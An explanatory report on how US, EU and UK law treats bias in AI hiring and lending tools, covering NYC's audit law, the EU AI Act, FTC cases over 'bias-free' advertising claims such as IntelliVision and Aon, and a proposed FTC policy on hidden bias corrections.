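An auditor is not independent if it helped to develop, distribute or use the tool. It also cannot work for the employer or vendor during the audit, or have a direct financial interest in either. The employer or vendor is allowed to pay for the audit. The audit of pymetrics's code would probably not qualify as independent under these rules, because pymetrics employees co-wrote it.

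The published summary must include the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of people in each group, their rates and the impact ratios. It need not include evidence that the tool predicts good work. Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.50 has complied and may go on using the tool, although rejected applicants can use that ratio as evidence.

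### Have employers complied?

In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for the documents that the law requires. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates.

The other 95% did not necessarily break the law, because the city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it override conclusions drawn from other factors. An employer can decide that its recruiters use the score as one factor among many, and it does not have to tell anyone. Wright and colleagues called the result "null compliance" because outsiders cannot distinguish an employer that the law does not cover from one that ignores it.

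The share of covered employers that posted an audit depends on how many of the 391 employers used a tool that the law covers. Claims Journal cites surveys in which more than 80% of US employers use AI tools in hiring. If 80% of the 391 used a covered tool, only about 6% of those had posted an audit. If the law's narrow definition covered just 10% of the employers, the figure would be 46%. Nobody outside the companies knows which is closer. Either way, a job seeker who wanted to compare employers would rarely have found an audit to read.

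The State Comptroller's audit of December 2025 gives better evidence, because it examined the city agency responsible for enforcement. The agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The agency relied mostly on complaints, and it had received only two in about two years. When the auditors made test calls about these tools to the city's 311 line, three-quarters of the calls did not reach the right place.

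Relying on complaints to enforce the law was never likely to work, because applicants usually learn about a screening tool from the notice that the employer is supposed to post. The people harmed by a non-compliant employer are therefore the least likely to know. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*), so a single violation lasting a year could cost about $550,000. That would deter an employer only if it expected someone to check.

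For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners and concluded that the law had not created an effective auditing regime. The interviewees disagreed about who counts as a legitimate auditor, and auditors struggled to get data from the companies. The evidence on compliance does not show that the law has reduced discrimination in hiring, though it cannot rule out that audits lead some vendors to fix problems before anyone publishes the results.

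### Colorado's retreat and California's alternative

Colorado's 2024 act, SB 24-205, would have gone much further. It covered important decisions in areas such as employment, lending, housing and health care, and would have required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable algorithmic discrimination. Most deployers would also have needed a risk-management programme and yearly impact assessments, which are written reviews of a system's purpose, data, risks and safeguards.

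None of this took effect. Legislators first postponed the start from February to June 2026, then replaced the act with SB 26-189, which drops both the duty of care and the impact assessments. The new law mainly requires deployers to tell people when an automated system affects an important decision about them, explain unfavourable decisions, and let people correct data or ask for human review. These rights may help someone whose record contains a mistake, but they are much less useful against a disparity that appears only when someone compares thousands of decisions, because a rejected applicant sees only their own.

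The 2024 act therefore provides no evidence on whether broad impact assessments work. Colorado's ordinary anti-discrimination law still applies to employers that use AI.

California's Civil Rights Council adopted employment rules, in force since October 2025, confirming that the state's discrimination law applies to automated decision systems. The rules do not require a bias audit, but a court can consider whether an employer tested its system, how recent and thorough the test was, what the results were and how the employer responded. This gives employers a better reason to test than New York's law does, since a good test can help their defence and the absence of one can count against them. They must also keep the relevant data for four years, which preserves the records an applicant would need to prove a disparity. But the incentive to test depends on someone suing, and applicants seldom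 know that software screened them.

### Europe's Facebook job-advert decisions

Indirect discrimination is Europe's counterpart to disparate impact. It occurs when an apparently neutral rule or practice puts people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule or practice is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. Two decisions about job adverts on Facebook show how this applies to an algorithm that outsiders cannot inspect.

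The campaign group Global Witness bought Facebook adverts for various jobs without targeting them by sex. Facebook's delivery algorithm, which chose who saw each advert, showed adverts for jobs such as mechanic mostly to men and adverts for jobs in child care mostly to women. Global Witness and women's rights organisations complained to the equality bodies in the Netherlands and France.

In February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Meta, Facebook's owner, had made an unlawful distinction by sex in how it showed job adverts. France's Defender of Rights, an independent public authority, reached a similar conclusion in October 2025, calling the system indirectly discriminatory. A woman who never sees an advert for a mechanic may not apply, and an employer's selection rates include only people who do. An employer could therefore treat every applicant equally and still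 hire from a pool that the algorithm had skewed.

Under EU equality law, once a complainant establishes facts from which discrimination may be presumed, the other side has to prove that there was none. The results of a few adverts, which anyone could buy, were therefore enough to require an explanation from Meta, and the complainants did not need its code or training data. Mobley and his fellow plaintiffs have a much harder task, because they have to prove causation without access to most of the relevant records.

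Meta would have had trouble arguing that the skew was necessary, because a less discriminatory alternative already existed. After a 2022 settlement with the US Justice Department over housing adverts, Meta built a system that compares the people who see an advert with the larger group eligible to see it, and adjusts delivery to narrow the difference. It later extended the system to job adverts in the United States. Meta might still have argued that the system made adverts less effective.

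Neither body can force Meta to comply, because their findings are not legally binding. Courts do give the findings weight if someone sues the company.

### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds duties that apply before anyone complains. It classes systems for recruitment, credit scoring and eligibility for public benefits as high-risk, with some exceptions. Most of the obligations fall on the provider, usually the vendor.

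Article 10 requires providers to examine their training, validation and test data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take suitable measures to detect, prevent and reduce them. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. Article 15 requires providers of systems that keep learning after release to reduce the risk that biased outputs become inputs for later training. Proskurina and colleagues reproduced this feedback loop in their experiments.

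The act sets no impact ratio or other numerical limit. For recruitment and credit systems, the provider normally checks its own compliance, so European employers will not automatically get an independent audit like New York's. Deployers have lighter duties than providers. They must monitor the system and, where they control the input data, ensure that it is relevant and sufficiently representative. Public bodies, some private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before they start using the system. A city that wanted to repeat Amsterdam's welfare experiment would probably need such an assessment, but an ordinary private employer would not.

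Testing for bias often requires the data that European privacy law protects most, such as ethnicity, health or sexual orientation. The AI Act lets providers of high-risk systems process these data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must also limit access, not share the data with other organisations, and delete them once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends. Sex and age are not specially protected, so a vendor can test for bias on those under ordinary privacy rules.

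Amendments in 2026 extended this permission to deployers and to systems outside the high-risk category. Including deployers fills a gap, because a model's results depend on the applicants and the cut-off, and the deployer may be the only one who knows both.

A correction can be unlawful even if the law permits using sensitive data to make it. In *Kalanke* (1995), the EU's Court of Justice rejected a rule that automatically preferred women over equally qualified men in jobs where women were under-represented. Two years later, in *Marschall*, it accepted a similar preference because the employer also had to consider reasons specific to each male candidate. Software that applies a lower cut-off to every woman looks more like the rule in *Kalanke*. European employers face a version of the American dilemma, but they have more freedom to use measures that leave the final decision open.

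The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due in August 2026, but the same amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems such as recruitment software, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. Meanwhile, Europe's standards bodies are writing the technical detail, including a draft standard, prEN 18283, that covers concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems.

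If the European Commission formally recognises the finished standard, vendors that follow it will be presumed to meet the parts of the act it covers. They could still lose a discrimination case, because equality law depends on what happened to the applicants.

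## When is a claim that an AI system is free of bias deceptive?

Consumer-protection law governs what vendors tell buyers about their AI systems. A vendor can therefore be liable for advertising a hiring tool as "bias-free" even if nobody proves that the tool rejected any applicant in violation of discrimination law. The main American rule is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which forbids unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. Only the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can enforce it, but most states have similar laws under which buyers can sue.

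### The test for deception

The FTC (1983) set out its test in a policy statement. A claim is deceptive if it meets three conditions:

1. The claim, or something the seller left out, is likely to mislead people. The FTC does not have to find a buyer who actually believed it.
2. It would mislead a consumer who is acting reasonably in the circumstances.
3. It is material, which means that it is likely to affect what people buy or how they use it.

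If reasonable buyers could understand a claim in several ways and one of those meanings is false, the seller is liable for the false one. Sellers are not liable for every foolish reading, such as the FTC's example of a customer who thinks that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. The rule is a problem for sellers who call a tool "bias-free", which could mean that the tool ignores race, that it selects every group at the same rate, or that it makes mistakes about every group equally often.

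The FTC judges an advertisement aimed at specialists by what those specialists know. A personnel manager will probably read "no adverse impact" as a statement about selection rates, which makes the claim easier to disprove. The manager may know that no tool is perfect, so a vendor could argue that the manager would not take "bias-free" literally. That argument is weaker when the buyer is a small employer without a personnel department.

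Materiality is rarely in doubt. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, and employers have reason to care about bias because they can be liable for it. Small print may not correct a misleading headline, since reasonable people often read only the headline.

The FTC generally ignores puffery, which is exaggeration so obvious that ordinary buyers do not take it seriously. "The friendliest hiring software in the world" would be puffery. The FTC did not treat "electronic miracle" as puffery in an advertisement for a television antenna, because the advertisement's other claims encouraged buyers to take the phrase seriously. "Bias-free" is further from puffery than "miracle" is, because buyers can take it seriously and testers can measure at least some of what the vendor is promising. "Fair" on its own is a harder case, but it becomes more specific when the vendor prints it next to "no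 adverse impact".

### Evidence before advertising

An objective claim implies that the seller has good grounds for it. In another policy statement, the FTC (1984) therefore requires companies to have a "reasonable basis" for such a claim before they publish it. Lawyers call this evidence substantiation. A company that lacks it breaks the law even if the claim later turns out to be true. The FTC may choose to consider later evidence when it decides whether to bring a case or how broad an order should be.

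How much evidence a company needs depends on the type of claim and product, the harm if the claim is false, the benefit if it is true, the cost of testing, and what experts consider reasonable. If a claim about a hiring tool is false, applicants can miss out on jobs and employers can be sued, which supports a demanding standard. But testing may be expensive because vendors often lack demographic data on applicants, which would support a less demanding one. If an advertisement refers to a level of proof, as in "tests prove", the company must have at least that level of proof.

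This rule makes claims that a system is free of bias much easier to challenge, because the FTC only has to establish that the vendor had no adequate test. It does not have to prove a claim false by finding a disparity, perhaps in data that only the vendor's customers hold.

### Employers as consumers

Most buyers of hiring software are companies. Many consumer laws protect only individuals, but Section 5 also protects businesses, as Mondaq's *The FTC Thinks B2B Customers Are Consumers* explains. The FTC has long used it to protect small and medium-sized businesses, and the few district courts that have considered the question seem to agree.

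The leading case is *FTC v. IFC Credit* (2008), in which a leasing company argued that small businesses and non-profit organisations were not consumers. The judge disagreed, reasoning that Congress could easily have restricted the act to individuals, according to JD Supra. The FTC later won a $20.3 million judgment in a case about misleading offers of finance to small businesses. A vendor that sells only to multinationals might still argue that its customers are not consumers, because these decisions do not bind other courts and mostly involve smaller victims.

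### IntelliVision and "zero gender or racial bias"

The clearest American example is the case of IntelliVision Technologies, a Californian company that sold face recognition software to manufacturers, firms that combine components into larger systems, and large end users. The software lets people unlock a home security system by looking at it. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, announced in December 2024, the company advertised "zero gender or racial bias" on its website at various times from late 2018 to early 2024. It also said its models were developed with multi-ethnic data "to ensure no built-in bias".

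The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, tests face-recognition software for two kinds of error. In a false match, the software treats two people as the same person, which could let a stranger into a house. In a false non-match, it fails to recognise someone, which could lock a resident out. NIST had found that many companies' algorithms produced more false matches for East Asian, American Indian, and West and East African faces than for Eastern European ones, and more for women than for men.

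IntelliVision submitted algorithms to NIST in 2019, 2022 and 2023. Their error rates differed by sex and region of birth. The FTC did not say by how much, so its complaint does not establish that the software was unusually biased. But even a modest difference would contradict a promise of "zero" bias. IntelliVision had also claimed one of the highest accuracy rates on the market, although in December 2023 its algorithms were not among NIST's 100 best for false non-matches.

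IntelliVision also claimed to have trained its models on "millions of faces", but the FTC alleged that it had used images of about 100,000 people and then generated variants of those images. Variants with new angles or lighting may help software recognise those people, but they do not add anyone from groups missing from the data. Even if the training data were perfectly balanced, only a test of the finished software's output could show whether its error rates are equal across groups.

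The FTC charged that IntelliVision's claims that its system was free of bias were false, misleading or unsubstantiated, so it did not have to prove them false. It alleged that the company had no testing to support them.

### What did "bias" mean?

All five commissioners voted for the complaint but did not agree on a definition of bias. Ferguson (2024), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, wrote that equal error rates are not necessarily the only or best definition. Others might look at the developers' intentions, at how carefully they tried to avoid disparities, or at whether a disparity reflects a real difference between groups.

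He supported the charge anyway because IntelliVision had used the word without defining it and so, in his view, had to substantiate every reasonable interpretation. One such interpretation was that the software had equal false-positive and false-negative rates, which it did not. He called the differences substantial, although the FTC had alleged only that the rates differed.

Ferguson's reasoning would make an unqualified claim that a hiring or credit tool is free of bias almost impossible to defend. The common measures of fairness conflict when base rates differ between groups, so an imperfect tool will be biased under at least one reasonable definition. The claim is easier to defend for face recognition, because no mathematical rule prevents a system from having equal rates of both kinds of error for every group. But Ferguson wrote only for himself, and a court might decide that ordinary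 buyers do not have such precise measures in mind.

### What the order requires

IntelliVision settled without admitting or denying the allegations, so no court has ruled on the FTC's theory. The FTC received no public comments on the final order and approved it 5-0 in January 2025.

The FTC's *Decision and Order* allows IntelliVision to make claims about accuracy or lack of bias only if it already has competent and reliable testing to support them. Qualified people must conduct and evaluate the tests objectively, using methods that experts generally accept. The order also forbids the company to misrepresent how its face recognition performs for people of different genders, ethnicities and skin tones.

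The company has to record the date, method and results of each test, the number of images and people included, and any changes it made to the images. It must also keep any information that contradicts the results, which makes it harder to advertise only the best of several tests. The order sets no maximum gap in results between groups. It also doesn't always require demographic data, although a company could hardly support a claim about racial bias without it.

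The order lasts 20 years and requires no payment. When it announced the settlement, the FTC said that each violation of the order could bring a civil penalty of up to $51,744. The order binds only IntelliVision, but other vendors can use it as a guide to what the FTC would expect. Samuel Levine, who then ran the agency's consumer-protection bureau, warned companies not to advertise "bias-free" AI unless they could support the claim.

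### Does the order still stand?

The FTC's final order against IntelliVision appears to still be in force. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan told the FTC to review all its final orders and, where appropriate, change or cancel those that unduly burden AI innovation. In December 2025 the FTC cancelled its order against Rytr, a company that sells AI writing tools. Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* describes this as the first action under the plan. In January 2026 the FTC's case page, *In the Matter of Intellivision Technologies Corp*, still listed the order against IntelliVision and showed no decision to cancel it.

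The FTC had objected to Rytr's tool because customers could use it to write fake reviews, whereas it objected to what IntelliVision itself had told buyers. When it cancelled the Rytr order, the FTC said it should not condemn a technology merely because someone might misuse it. Ferguson had dissented from the original Rytr complaint and supported the one against IntelliVision, and the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* lists him as chairman. That makes a reversal on IntelliVision less likely, though it does not rule one out.

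### What hiring vendors have claimed

Similar promises are common in hiring. *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) examined the public statements of 18 vendors of algorithmic assessments. Most vendors mentioned bias on their websites, but fewer than half discussed adverse impact or legal compliance for their own products. Those that explained their approach often relied on the four-fifths rule. Employers could therefore read about bias on a vendor's website without learning what the vendor had measured.

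An American advocacy group, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), had already tried to use Section 5 against one of these vendors. In November 2019 it filed a complaint with the FTC against HireVue, whose software scored recorded job interviews. EPIC called the assessments unfair because candidates could not know how the software judged them and because the software might be biased. Its narrower deception claim was that HireVue had denied using facial recognition although its software analysed candidates' faces.

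The dispute was over the meaning of "facial recognition." Many people understand it as identifying someone, which HireVue said it did not do. EPIC used a broader meaning that included reading expressions. The FTC later adopted a similarly broad definition in the IntelliVision order, covering software that infers mood or personality from a face. That does not mean HireVue's denial was deceptive in 2019, but a vendor can get into trouble by relying on the narrower of two reasonable meanings. HireVue announced in January 2021 that it had stopped using facial analysis, and the FTC never announced any action against the company.

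### The complaint about Aon's hiring tests

In May 2024, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) more directly challenged bias-free claims by Aon Consulting, which said it administered more than 30 million assessments a year. The ACLU's *Complaint and Request for Investigation, Injunction, and Other Relief* quotes Aon's websites describing its assessments as "bias-free" and "fair", with "no adverse impact". One page said talent assessments were "scientifically proven" not to have bias for or against any group. A guide for candidates said there was "no possibility of bias", because online tests need no supervisor.

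The strongest evidence against these claims came from Aon's own technical manuals. One of Aon's tests, gridChallenge, measures working memory by asking people to remember the positions of shapes while doing a distracting task. In Aon's study, white test-takers had a higher average score than every other racial or ethnic group it reported.

The size of the disparity depends on the cut-off. The table shows the estimated impact ratio compared with white test-takers, assuming each group's scores follow a bell curve of the same width and the employer uses only this test.

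| Group | Average gap in standard deviations | Ratio if 80% of white test-takers pass | Ratio if 50% pass | Ratio if 10% pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.48 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.39 |
| Two or more ethnicities | 0.38 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| Hispanic or Latino | 0.37 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| Asian | 0.35 | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.51 |

A lenient employer might therefore meet the four-fifths rule, but a selective one would probably fail it for all four groups. Aon's marketing mentioned a client that had screened out 62% of applicants with an assessment. If an employer used gridChallenge alone and passed 38% of white applicants, the pass rate for Black applicants would be about 57% of the white rate. Some of Aon's other tests had larger gaps between Black and white test-takers. In one sample, the gap on a reasoning test called switchChallenge was 1.21 standard deviations.

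Aon had claimed "no adverse impact" without specifying a cut-off or a job, and its own data did not support that claim. The calculations do not prove that any employer discriminated, because real applicants may differ from the people in Aon's studies and an employer can combine the test with other information.

The evidence on disability is less direct. ADEPT-15, Aon's personality test, asks people to choose between statements about themselves. The ACLU's client, an autistic job applicant, remembered a statement about having difficulty telling how someone feels from their face. That statement closely resembles a question used to screen for autism. Studies also find that autistic people, on average, score differently on several of the traits ADEPT-15 measures. However, the ACLU could not show a disparity because it did not have ADEPT-15 scores for applicants with and without autism.

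The substantiation rule applies to Aon's advertised claim that it developed the test to have minimal differences by disability status. Aon's 166-page technical manual described only one step aimed at disability, a review by outside lawyers. The manual's examples concerned words such as "seeing" and "hearing", which have little to do with autism or depression. Aon may have had better evidence that it did not publish. If it had none, the claim was unsubstantiated even if the test does not discriminate.

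The case against vidAssess-AI, Aon's video-interview tool, depends even more on inference. The tool reportedly used an IBM system to transcribe what candidates said. Researchers in 2020 found that an IBM system made about twice as many errors for Black speakers as for white ones, but the ACLU acknowledged that Aon might have used a different version.

The ACLU also argued that job applicants count as consumers, citing earlier FTC orders that included people seeking work with a company. The candidate guide gives this argument some practical importance, because an applicant who believes that bias is impossible has less reason to ask for an adjustment to the test.

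Aon responded that its assessments follow industry best practices and EEOC guidelines, and that clients use them alongside other screening. Both statements could be true without supporting a claim of "no adverse impact". The FTC has not announced any action on the complaint. It stated in a 1984 policy that it will rarely make such investigations public before they are complete, so the lack of an announcement does not show that it found nothing wrong.

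### Few cases since IntelliVision

Very few cases concern fairness claims. Regulators have continued to challenge AI companies' claims about what their products can do, but not claims that the products are unbiased. In 2025 the FTC acted against Workado, which had advertised a detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate, although a test on general text found it to be 53% accurate. In August 2026 the FTC (2026) finalised orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay $930,000 over false claims about an AI marketing service called "Active Listening".

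In the nearest state case, the student lender Earnest Operations agreed in July 2025 to pay $2.5 million to settle allegations by the Massachusetts attorney general, including that it had failed to test its lending models for disparate impact. That case also did not concern advertising. No court appears to have decided in 2025 or 2026 whether a claim that an AI system was free of bias was deceptive. A 2026 FTC proposal raises the separate question of whether correcting outputs for bias can deceive users.

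Employers have a good reason not to bring such cases. To prove that a vendor's tool was biased, an employer might have to produce evidence that its own hiring was discriminatory, which rejected applicants could then use against it. Rival vendors have the expertise to challenge one another, but many make similar claims.

### European and British advertising rules

European law has separate rules for advertising to consumers and to businesses. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 protects consumers from claims that are false, or that are likely to deceive the average consumer even if they are literally correct. It applies only if the claim is also likely to change the consumer's decision. The directive expressly covers claims about test results. It would apply if a company advertised a home security system to households as having zero racial bias.

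A hiring vendor usually sells to employers, so a different directive, from 2006, is more relevant. It forbids misleading advertising that is likely to affect a business's decisions or harm a competitor. Some countries, such as Germany and France, also apply parts of their rules on misleading commercial practices to business buyers.

Britain has similar laws. Since April 2025, its Competition and Markets Authority has been able to fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover for misleading consumers, without first going to court. Separate regulations protect businesses from being misled. The Advertising Standards Authority, an industry-funded body, applies an advertising code that covers companies' own websites. It cannot impose fines, but it can publish its rulings and tell companies to withdraw advertisements.

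| Rule | When the seller must prove an objective claim | Business buyers covered? |
|---|---|---|
| US, Section 5 | The seller must have evidence before publishing | Yes, according to the FTC and a few district courts |
| EU, 2005 directive | When a court or authority asks for proof | No, unless national law adds them |
| EU, 2006 directive | When a court or authority asks for proof | Yes |
| UK advertising code | The seller must have documents before publishing | Yes, because it protects anyone likely to see the advertisement |

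The European directives let a court or authority treat a factual claim as inaccurate if the seller cannot prove it. A vendor that tests its product only after a complaint might still be able to defend its claim in the EU if the results are good. In the United States, it would already have broken the law by making the claim before testing, although the FTC might choose not to pursue it.

European advertising rules seem to protect job applicants less than the ACLU claims American rules do. Someone who takes a test for an employer does not buy anything from the vendor, so a false statement in the candidate guide may fall outside the consumer directive. Discrimination law would still cover the test itself.

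### Five ways to describe the same tool

Suppose a vendor has tested a hiring tool, found similar selection rates for men and women, and wants to say so in an advertisement.

"Bias-free" would be the riskiest choice. It covers every protected characteristic, every common meaning of bias and every employer, while the vendor has measured one gap in one population. Adding "based on internal testing" in small print would not narrow the claim enough. A larger test would not support the claim either, because no sample can rule out every small gap. The same reasoning should apply under the European and British rules, which would require the vendor to prove a factual claim that no available test can establish.

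"Independently audited" may be literally true and still mislead. Many buyers will assume that the auditor examined the product they are buying and found no serious problem, but neither has to be true. New York City's law, for example, requires an independent audit but sets no minimum impact ratio.

HireVue's announcement in January 2021 shows how much can depend on an audit's scope. The company publicised an audit by O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing and said the audit had found that HireVue's assessments worked as advertised on fairness and bias. Alex Engler, then at the Brookings Institution, read the audit and objected that it covered one specific use and did not examine the facial analysis that critics had attacked. A vendor that mentions an audit should therefore say who conducted it, who paid for it, which product and version it covered, and what it found. European consumer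 law also bans outright any false claim that a public or private body has approved a product.

"Passes the four-fifths rule" is more precise, and a personnel manager can understand it, but the vendor still has to say for which jobs and at what cut-off the tool passed. A tool can pass overall and fail for particular jobs, as pymetrics's did, or pass at a lenient cut-off and fail at a strict one, as in the calculations from Aon's data. Without these details, an employer could reasonably take the claim to mean that the tool will pass in its own hiring, which the vendor cannot know. The employer might also wrongly assume that passing makes the tool lawful.

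The vendor could instead claim, for example, that its tool is "less biased than human recruiters". It would then need to measure the bias of both, preferably on the same applications. Citing research that people are biased is not enough. One experiment with employers and one with GPT-3.5 Turbo, both described earlier, found racial gaps of almost the same size. But they do not show that the model and the employers were equally biased, because they used different applications and measured different decisions.

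Whether an AI system is less biased than people can also depend on the group. Amsterdam's caseworkers and the city's original welfare model were biased against opposite groups, so neither was simply less biased. A vendor could support a narrower comparison by giving recruiters and the tool the same applications, changing the names, and reporting the gap for each group.

The safest wording describes what the vendor actually tested:

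> "In March 2026, version 3.2 recommended 3,000 of 6,000 women and 3,000 of 6,000 men who applied for call-centre jobs at two employers. At the 95% confidence level, women's selection rate was between 96% and 104% of men's."

Vendors may find this claim too long for a banner, but an employer can check it and see that it doesn't cover race, age, disability or other jobs. The claim can still mislead by omission. If the vendor also compared racial groups and found an impact ratio of 0.60, an advertisement that mentioned only sex could give employers a false impression of the whole test. The claim could also mislead if the vendor ran the test at ten pairs of employers and chose the best result. A large "Fair AI" badge above the claim could undo the benefit of its careful wording, because the FTC considers an advertisement's overall impression.

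The vendor also has to keep the claim current. If it replaces version 3.2 and leaves the advertisement online, buyers will reasonably assume that the figures describe the product now on sale. Until it has tested the new version, the vendor should remove the claim or clearly say that the claim refers to an older one.

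## Can correcting an output for bias deceive users?

In a policy proposed in July 2026, the FTC argued that correcting an output for bias can deceive users. Under the proposal, an AI company may break the law if it changes its system's outputs to serve an aim that users did not choose and would not expect. The FTC counts avoiding unequal outcomes between groups as one such aim. The proposal applies Section 5 of the FTC Act to hidden corrections. The case against IntelliVision relied on the same law but concerned a promise that software had no bias.

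### From executive order to proposal

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025 to replace differing state AI laws with one national policy. It directed the FTC to explain how Section 5 affects state laws that require companies to alter the "truthful outputs of AI models". *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Arnold & Porter, says the order singled out Colorado's AI act as a law that could force models to produce false results.

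The FTC voted 2–0 to seek comments on its answer to this question. In its announcement (2026), the agency said that Colorado's law appears to coerce companies into altering outputs to advance the state's ideological objectives. By then Colorado had replaced that law with a narrower one, mainly about notices, explanations and appeals.

The comment period for the *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) closed on 31 July. At the end of August, the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, still listed it as a proposal, and no final version appears to have followed. Courts normally review only final decisions, so a lawsuit against the policy would probably have to wait for one. Even a final policy statement would only describe how the FTC interprets the law, and the agency would still have to prove deception in each case.

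### The FTC's argument

The argument has four steps:

1. AI companies tell people, explicitly or by implication, that their systems aim for the best output that technology and resources allow. The FTC cites marketing by OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, including the phrases "truth-seeking AI companion" and "Like an expert in your pocket".
2. Users rely on this. The FTC cites a figure that people accept AI outputs without checking them more than 90% of the time.
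3. A company that steers outputs towards a different aim without telling users is therefore likely to mislead them. Its motive is no defence, even if it was trying to obey a state law.
4. A state law that requires such deception conflicts with Section 5. Federal law prevails in a conflict, so the state law is "impliedly preempted", which means that it has no effect to that extent even though Congress never expressly overrode it.

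Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) says the FTC is concerned about steering motivated by ideology, political or public pressure, or fear of liability under state law, among other reasons. Its main example is a company that secretly trains a model to distort answers to factual questions in order to correct "historical injustices". BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* points out that all but one of the FTC's examples are hypothetical.

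There is little evidence that companies do this. Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement*, traces the evidence to one news story about an Anthropic employee's remarks. He argues that the FTC, which demands evidence from advertisers, should meet a similar standard.

### Errors, refusals and disclosure

Ordinary mistakes are not deceptive under the proposal. Language models sometimes invent facts, which developers call hallucination, and the FTC accepts that the limits of the technology can cause this. A company could still get into trouble for claiming that it happens less often than it does. Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* (2026) adds that blocking illegal content and preventing cyberattacks would not raise concerns either.

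A company can also avoid deception by making clear to users that it puts other objectives ahead of those they requested or would expect, according to Compliance Alliance's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). A sentence buried in the terms of service, or a single notice that later marketing contradicts, may not be enough. The more a disclosure conflicts with what people expect, the more prominent and persistent it must be, as Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Ideological Manipulation* (2026) explains.

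Arnold & Porter ask whether a company could comply by simply stating that it designs its outputs to follow the law, including anti-discrimination law. The proposal leaves this open. If such a statement is enough, most vendors could comply with one sentence. If the FTC expects an explanation of each correction beside each result, the burden would be much heavier. That burden could also fall on deployers, because a company that fine-tunes a leading model for its own customers may be responsible for steering it without controlling much of how it works.

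### Does reducing bias reduce accuracy?

The FTC's theory is strongest when a correction makes the output a worse answer to the user's request. Whether a correction does this depends on why the system treated the groups unequally.

Suppose a call centre uses a vendor's software to rank applicants by how many calls they will resolve. The vendor trained the software on ratings from managers who scored women 10 points lower than men who did the same work. Anna would resolve slightly more calls than Ben, and fair ratings would be 78 for her and 75 for him. But the software has learned the managers' bias, so it predicts 68 for Anna and ranks Ben first.

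The vendor then retrains the software on calls resolved, and Anna moves to the top. This correction reduces a disparity and brings the ranking closer to what the employer asked for, so there is no reason to call it deceptive under the FTC's test. The software would look less accurate only if someone measured it against the old label, as with the health-care algorithm that predicted costs instead of illness.

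Now suppose a lender asks for the 900 applicants most likely to repay a loan. Two groups of 1,000 people apply. In group 1, 600 people have a 90% chance of repaying and 400 have a 60% chance. In group 2, 300 have a 90% chance and 700 have a 60% chance. Assume these figures are right. The table shows what happens if the vendor's software narrows the gap in approvals between the groups while keeping the total at 900.

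| Selection rule | Group 1 approved | Group 2 approved | Impact ratio | Expected defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely to repay | 600 | 300 | 0.50 | 90 |
| Meet the four-fifths rule | 500 | 400 | 0.80 | 120 |
| Equal selection rates | 450 | 450 | 1.00 | 135 |

A lender that asked for the results in the first row and unknowingly received those in the third would have 50% more defaults. It would want to know, and it could reasonably say that the vendor had misled it. This is the strongest form of the FTC's argument, and it doesn't depend on political views.

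But discrimination law doesn't automatically require the third row, because the lender could try to justify its original rule. The vendor might also find an equally accurate model with a smaller gap, and would then have no loss to disclose.

The National Consumer Law Center submitted the comment *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* on behalf of low-income clients. It says that the FTC wrongly assumes that any attempt to reduce bias makes a system less accurate, contrary to more than a decade of research. The call-centre example supports the Center, but the lending example shows that reducing bias can sometimes reduce accuracy, so a vendor has to measure the loss.

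In its comment on the proposal, the ACLU (2026) argues that biased training data make outputs less accurate. Its example is a LinkedIn algorithm that promoted male candidates over female ones because the men looked for jobs more aggressively, not because they were better qualified. Correcting this improved the results for a recruiter who wanted the best-qualified people, but if the recruiter wanted people likely to apply, the original ranking may have been a good prediction. Whether the correction "suppressed accuracy" therefore depends on what the recruiter had asked for.

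### The case for the FTC

Users can rarely detect steering for themselves. The lender in the example sees 900 names but cannot tell which names the software would otherwise have chosen. The lender might learn of the extra defaults years later and blame the economy. Rules against deception exist largely because sellers know facts that buyers cannot see.

One well-known correction went wrong in February 2024, when users found that Google's Gemini drew racially diverse pictures of America's founding fathers and of German soldiers from the Second World War. Google had tuned the system to show a range of people. It paused the feature and said that it had failed to account for requests where a range was clearly wrong. Most people who ask for a picture of a historical figure expect some resemblance, and users had no warning of the adjustment.

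Audits described earlier found that several of the newer language models favour women and Black candidates in hiring. An employer that asked for the best applicant would want to know that. The preference would fit the FTC's theory if a developer had caused it on purpose, but no one has shown this.

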